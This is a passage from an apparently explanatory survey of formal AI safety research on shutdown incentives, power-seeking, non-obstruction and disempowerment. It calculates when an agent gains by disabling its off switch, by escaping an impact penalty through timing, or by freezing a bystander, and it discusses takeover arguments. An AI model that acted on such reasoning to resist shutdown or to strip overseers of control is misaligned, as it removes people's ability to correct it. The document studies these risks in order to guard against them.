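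The planning version looks further ahead, comparing disabling the switch and then doing nothing for several steps with doing nothing throughout, which ends in shutdown. This makes the penalty for disabling the switch about 0.67. Reaching the goal ends the episode, which also removes every auxiliary option, so the net reward for reaching it is only 1 − 0.67 = 0.33. The agent therefore does better to accept shutdown. By the same rough arithmetic, it would disable the switch if λ were below about one half.

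Soares and colleagues object that a capable agent will look for a way round penalties, and this applies to AUP too. AUP is less vulnerable than a list of forbidden actions because it penalises the effect on the agent's abilities, whatever the method. Hiding somewhere in the factory would incur much the same penalty as disabling the switch. But the failure without planning shows that an agent may still escape the penalty through timing.

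The designers also have to choose λ. Turner suggests starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent does something useful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead adjusts λ while the system runs and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

### When only the human loses

Suppose a robot changes the door codes in a building with six rooms. The robot opens the doors by radio, so its attainable utility stays the same for every goal and the penalty is zero. A person who could enter any room can now enter only one. If the rooms' values to her are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the expected value of the best room she can enter falls from 6/7 to 1/2.

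Adding auxiliary goals about people doesn't solve this. If one of them is "the person is in room 3", the robot could still achieve it by opening the door for her, so its attainable utility for that goal doesn't change either. Turner gives the example of someone who seizes a settlement and hires guards. The new owner could still return the land to the previous owner by leaving, but the previous owner can no longer get it back on their own.

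The same gap affects the off switch. Suppose the agent assigns probability q to its overseer stopping it if it does nothing. If its comparison looks far enough ahead, disabling the switch changes its attainable utilities by a fraction of about q, so the penalty is about λq. With λ = 0.67 and q = 0.01, that is 0.007. This still deters an agent that would disable the switch only to avoid being stopped, since the gain from avoiding a stop is also proportional to q. But if cutting the switch's wiring would save the agent 0.01 on some unrelated job, that is more than the penalty, so the agent gains by cutting it. If the agent is sure the overseer will never press the switch, there is no penalty for disabling it, and she would then be unable to stop the agent if she later changed her mind.

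### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

The shutdown theorems compare an agent's options, so an argument for worrying about them must also link the agent's gains to people's losses. *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (TurnTrout, 2020), which Turner posted under an online name, proposes such a link: "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." Here, a catastrophe for someone is an event that destroys their ability to get what they want.

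The argument has several steps, and only part of it has been proved:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| For most reward functions, optimal policies keep options open and avoid shutdown | Theorem, for finite MDPs with suitable symmetries |
| An agent that gains enough power takes some of it from people | Proved only in special cases |
| People who keep control of the future can still achieve much of what they value | Informal argument |
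| Agents usually have a reason to take control from people only because it helps with their own goals | Informal argument |

The second step relies on competition for resources. Turner imagines two agents, Ogre and Giant, each rewarded for its own power. They compete despite having identical reward functions, because each could do more if the other had less. The third step supposes that human values are not so delicate that one mistake ruins everything. People can usually recover from a bad outcome if they still have time, energy and resources, but they may not be able to if they have lost control.

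Turner allows exceptions to the conjecture. An agent whose best policy is to do nothing is unaligned but harmless, and one that values human suffering would cause a catastrophe even without a motive to gain power. The conjecture also doesn't cover accidents, such as an AI that mismanages a power grid and triggers a war. Turner later added a warning that the post treats reward functions as specifying an agent's goals, which he now considers a misconception about how training works. He is objecting to inferring a trained system's behaviour from its reward function, so his objection doesn't affect theorems about optimal policies.

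### Non-obstruction

Turner also proposed a standard that measures what people can achieve instead of what the agent can. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals if, for every goal P in the set,

**what the human would achieve for P with the AI on ≥ what she would achieve for P with it off**

Both sides assume that she pursues P as well as she realistically can. The AI follows the same policy throughout and need not know her goal, so it can serve different goals only by letting her choices affect what happens.

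In one of his examples, a person who leaves the AI off can get donuts or dogs. The AI can also provide pancakes. In the table below, she scores 1 if she gets what she wants and 0 otherwise. The last two rows extend his example.

| AI | Wants pancakes | Wants donuts | Wants dogs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Always provides pancakes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Lets her choose pancakes or donuts | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
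| Lets her choose any of the three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The AI in the third row leaves her average unchanged but obstructs her if she wants dogs. If an AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals, it cannot lower her POWER for any distribution over that set. Non-obstruction is therefore stricter than a rule against lowering her POWER.

The definition also covers manipulation without defining it separately. If an AI adviser gets someone to buy blue shoes regardless of what she wanted beforehand, it obstructs her for every goal that ranks other shoes higher, provided that she would have bought better ones without the adviser.

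An AI can be non-obstructive without being corrigible. Turner describes an AI that gives people more power over their future but that nobody can modify. Conversely, an AI might let people correct it but act too fast for them to do so in time. Turner still recommends building AI systems that accept correction, because designers will find it hard to verify that an AI is non-obstructive for a wide range of goals.

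Under the comparison with leaving the AI off, an AI that kills everyone leaves nobody worse off if another AI would soon have killed everyone anyway. Turner suggests limiting the comparison to a short period, such as a month or a year, and asking what people could do by their own efforts. Some goals also have to be left out of the set, such as the goal that nobody ever turn on an AI, because turning on any AI obstructs it.

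Carey and Everitt adapt the idea to their shutdown problem. They keep the agent's policy fixed and vary the human's utility function and how she makes requests. The policy is obstructive if, after one of these changes, it no longer benefits her and does no better than shutdown. The chatbot that inverts its instructions fails in this way when its user comes to care only about being obeyed.

They prove that a policy that is non-obstructive under every change that preserves the human's vigilance must be obedient and must keep her vigilant. The proof only needs to vary her utility function. For example, if an agent sometimes ignores a request to stop, then under some utility function, continuing on those occasions would be bad enough to leave her worse off overall. An agent that must be safe whatever she values therefore has to respond to her requests.

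Carey and Everitt's version concerns a shutdown decision, while Turner's applies to any way of pursuing a goal. An agent could pass a test about shutdown and still leave the human with fewer options than she had before anyone turned it on, if shutting it down would not restore the lost options.

### POWER with more than one player

Single-agent POWER treats everyone else as part of the environment. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021), by Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner, extends it to games in which each player privately learns their own goal and then all players act at once. A player's POWER depends on the strategies of the others:

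**POWER = E[the highest expected reward the player could get, given their goal and the others' strategies]**

The definition averages over the goals the player might have. It uses what the player could get by responding as well as possible, even if they actually respond badly.

A game is constant-sum if the players' rewards always add up to the same total, C. Whatever strategies the players use, none of them can be receiving more than their best possible response would give. Each player's POWER is therefore at least their actual expected reward. Adding over the players gives

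**sum of POWER ≥ sum of expected rewards = C**

The two sides are equal only if every player is already responding as well as possible, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. With two players in equilibrium, one human and one AI, this means

**human POWER = C − AI POWER**

If C is 10 and the AI raises its own POWER from 4 to 7, the human's POWER falls from 6 to 3, provided both play optimally before and after the change.

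The total can be larger away from equilibrium. Suppose a human and an AI each choose one of two doors. The human gets 1 if both choose the same door, and the AI gets 1 otherwise.

| Human chooses left | AI chooses left | Human POWER | AI POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Always | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 70% of the time | Always | 1 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 70% of the time | 50% of the time | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
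| 50% of the time | 50% of the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

When both players always choose left, the AI loses every time but could always win by switching. Each player has POWER because the other is predictable. Between the second and third rows, the AI stops being predictable, and the human's POWER halves while the AI's stays the same. A human can therefore lose POWER simply because an AI stops making mistakes she could have exploited.

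One commenter found the theorem rather obvious, since a player has less room to win against a better opponent. Turner replied that he had first expected the total to be constant whatever strategies the players used, which the theorem disproves. The result is one formal case of the conjecture's second step, but it relies on the strong assumption that the players' interests are constant-sum. The interests of people and AI systems are not always constant-sum, because both can benefit from repairs, electricity or new knowledge.

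The follow-up post *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* treats identical rewards and constant-sum rewards as two extremes of a more general relation between alignment and competition for POWER. Stavrianos and Turner suspect that players with identical rewards each have as much POWER as they could. This can hold only if the players coordinate well. For example, suppose two players each get 10 if both choose right, 1 if both choose left, and 0 otherwise. If both choose left, neither can get more than 1 by switching alone.

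### Independent goals

Most goals an AI might have would be neither identical nor directly opposed to a person's. Edouard Harris studied this case in a series of posts from 2022. He calculated the POWER of two agents on a nine-square grid, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. Even when their goals were independent, positions that increased one agent's POWER tended to reduce the other's. On a larger grid with a more complicated layout, Harris found a stronger conflict when the agents could not occupy the same square.

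Harris considers the set-up a useful model of the long-run limit, but not of the transition to it. The grid results also don't show that independent goals lead to conflict in every environment.

A small calculation helps show when they do. Suppose a person and an AI will both end up in one of six places, and either may get to choose which. Each place is worth between 0 and 1 to each of them, with every value equally likely. Whoever chooses picks the place they value most.

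| Relation between goals | Person chooses: value to person, to AI | AI chooses: value to person, to AI | Person's loss if the AI takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.86, 0.86 | 0.86, 0.86 | 0 |
| Independent | 0.86, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.86 | 0.36 |
| Opposed | 0.86, 0.14 | 0.14, 0.86 | 0.71 |

If the AI's goals are independent of the person's, its favourite place is on average no better or worse for her than one picked at random. She loses because she no longer gets to choose, but half as much as she would if the AI wanted the opposite of what she wants. Partial agreement reduces her expected loss further, to 0.18 if their goals are identical half the time and independent otherwise.

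The conflict in the table arises because a single choice affects both the AI and the person. If they could go to separate places and did not care where the other went, the AI's control over its own destination would not leave the person worse off. If the AI already makes the choice and gets six more places to choose from, its expected value rises from 6/7 to 12/13. The expected value for a person with independent goals stays at 0.5. If her goals were opposed to the AI's, it would fall from 1/7 to 1/13.

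An AI with independent goals has a reason to take control from people when they control something it needs or might choose an outcome that conflicts with its goals, such as shutdown. It has no reason to make things worse for people as an end in itself.

### A bystander who loses power

An AI that helps one person can reduce another's power. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, study an assistant that serves a user while a bystander pursues their own goals nearby. The assistant has no information about the bystander's goals, and its objective does not include them.

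They measure control by empowerment, the mutual information between a person's actions over the next few steps and the resulting state. It is higher when the outcome depends more on what the person does. If someone is equally likely to make any of four moves, and each leads to a different square, they have two bits of empowerment. If boxes block two of the moves, so that both leave the person in the same place, they have 1.5 bits. If every move has the same result, they have none. Unlike POWER, empowerment does not depend on how good the outcomes are for any goal.

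Yang and colleagues add up each person's empowerment over an episode, with later steps discounted, and call the total J. The assistant disempowers the bystander if

**D = J(bystander, with a reference assistant) − J(bystander, with the trained assistant) > 0**

In the experiments, the reference is an assistant that acts at random.

Their theorem concerns what they call local tradeoff actions, which help the user at the bystander's expense. Suppose each such action lowers the bystander's empowerment value by at least δ. Let η measure how much more often the trained assistant takes these actions than the reference does, with later steps discounted, and let ε be the most that the bystander could gain from all the other differences between the two assistants. Then the bystander loses power whenever

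**ηδ > ε**

For example, if η is 3, δ is 0.5 and ε is 1, the bystander's total falls by at least 0.5.

The theorem shows that the bystander loses if the losses from these actions outweigh any offsetting effects, but it doesn't show how often that will happen. Because δ includes later losses, one blocked door could be counted at several steps. The term ε then has to correct for the double counting, which makes ε hard to estimate in advance.

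The experiments used randomly generated 5 × 5 grids with walls and movable boxes, 100 for each level of ability. The researchers trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. The table gives the percentage of grids in which the bystander lost power.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
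|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from outside the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The objective made a large difference for the two more capable assistants, but no statistically significant difference for the two that had to stand next to a box. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant freezes the bystander because it treats the bystander's movements as noise that interferes with its predictions about the user. The other assistant already assumes that the bystander moves at random when it estimates the user's future options, so it has less reason to freeze the bystander.

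The assistants reduced the bystander's power in several other ways. Some assistants that could push but not pull boxes moved them towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Others narrowed a passage with boxes and stood in it. In one grid, the bystander began trapped in a corner by a box, which the assistant never moved because doing so would not have helped the user.

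In that last case, leaving the bystander trapped counts as disempowerment because the reference is a random assistant, which sometimes frees the bystander by accident. It would not count if the reference were an assistant that did nothing, so the percentages could change with a different reference. They also measure how often the bystander lost power rather than how much.

The program that generates the grids starts the user where boxes can trap them, which gives the assistant something to do. The empowerment estimate samples each of a person's possible first moves equally often, while the assistant and everyone else move at random for three steps. It therefore mainly reflects how the assistant has arranged the grid, and less what the assistant would do next.

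Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 110 layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but it significantly reduced the user's reward. It also requires deciding how much weight to give each person, which becomes harder as the number of bystanders grows.

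These results are directly relevant to oversight if the bystander is the person responsible for stopping the assistant. An assistant that freezes this supervisor because she gets in the user's way removes her influence as effectively as one that disables her switch, even if its goal doesn't involve avoiding shutdown.

### Rewarding human power

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham go further and propose an agent whose whole objective is human power. The agent uses a model of the world to calculate an aggregate measure of people's long-term power. It gets no separate reward for completing a task, so it is useful only to the extent that its help makes people more able to pursue their own goals. The agent maximises softly, favouring actions that score higher without always choosing the best one. This should limit the damage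 when a small error in the measure makes a bad action look slightly better than the alternatives.

They offer the "cautious assessment" that this might be beneficial and safer than giving an agent a direct utility function. One reason to expect this is that designers can use the measure without working out what people want. An agent that seizes resources from people, or leaves them unable to act, would also lower its own score. In the door-code example, the robot would have a reason to leave the codes alone, which it lacks under AUP.

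Much depends on how the measure combines different people's power. If it is a simple sum, taking 0.5 from one overseer's power would be worthwhile if it raised the power of 1,000 other people by 0.001 each, because the total gain of 1 exceeds the loss. A measure can give extra weight to people with little power, for instance by adding up logarithms, but this may not be enough to protect the overseer. If her power falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the sum of logarithms drops by 0.81, but it rises by 2 if the other 1,000 people each go from 0.5 to 0.501. As in Clark's argument about an agent that values human welfare, the few people who can stop the agent have little weight compared with everyone else.

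Power is also different from using it. Suppose a person can reach six places with an agent's help and two others only if she switches the agent off. With values again uniform between 0 and 1, her POWER is 8/9 while she has the choice. If she switches the agent off, it falls to 2/3. If the agent disables the switch, it is 6/7. An agent that cares about her POWER after she has made her decision compares

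**6/7 if it disables the switch, with q × 2/3 + (1 − q) × 8/9 if it doesn't**

where q is the probability that she will press it. Disabling the switch scores higher whenever q is above 1/7. The agent protects her ability to stop it as long as she is unlikely to use that ability, and gains by taking it away when she is likely to. Giving the off switch more weight in the measure would raise the threshold. So would an agent whose help was less valuable, since she would then lose less by doing without it.

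This toy measure is simpler than one a designer would choose, but the designer of any such measure has to decide how to treat a person who deliberately gives up some of her options. She may stop the agent for a good reason that the measure leaves out. For example, one of the six places the agent can take her might be dangerous, and an average over possible goals would still count it as an option worth having.
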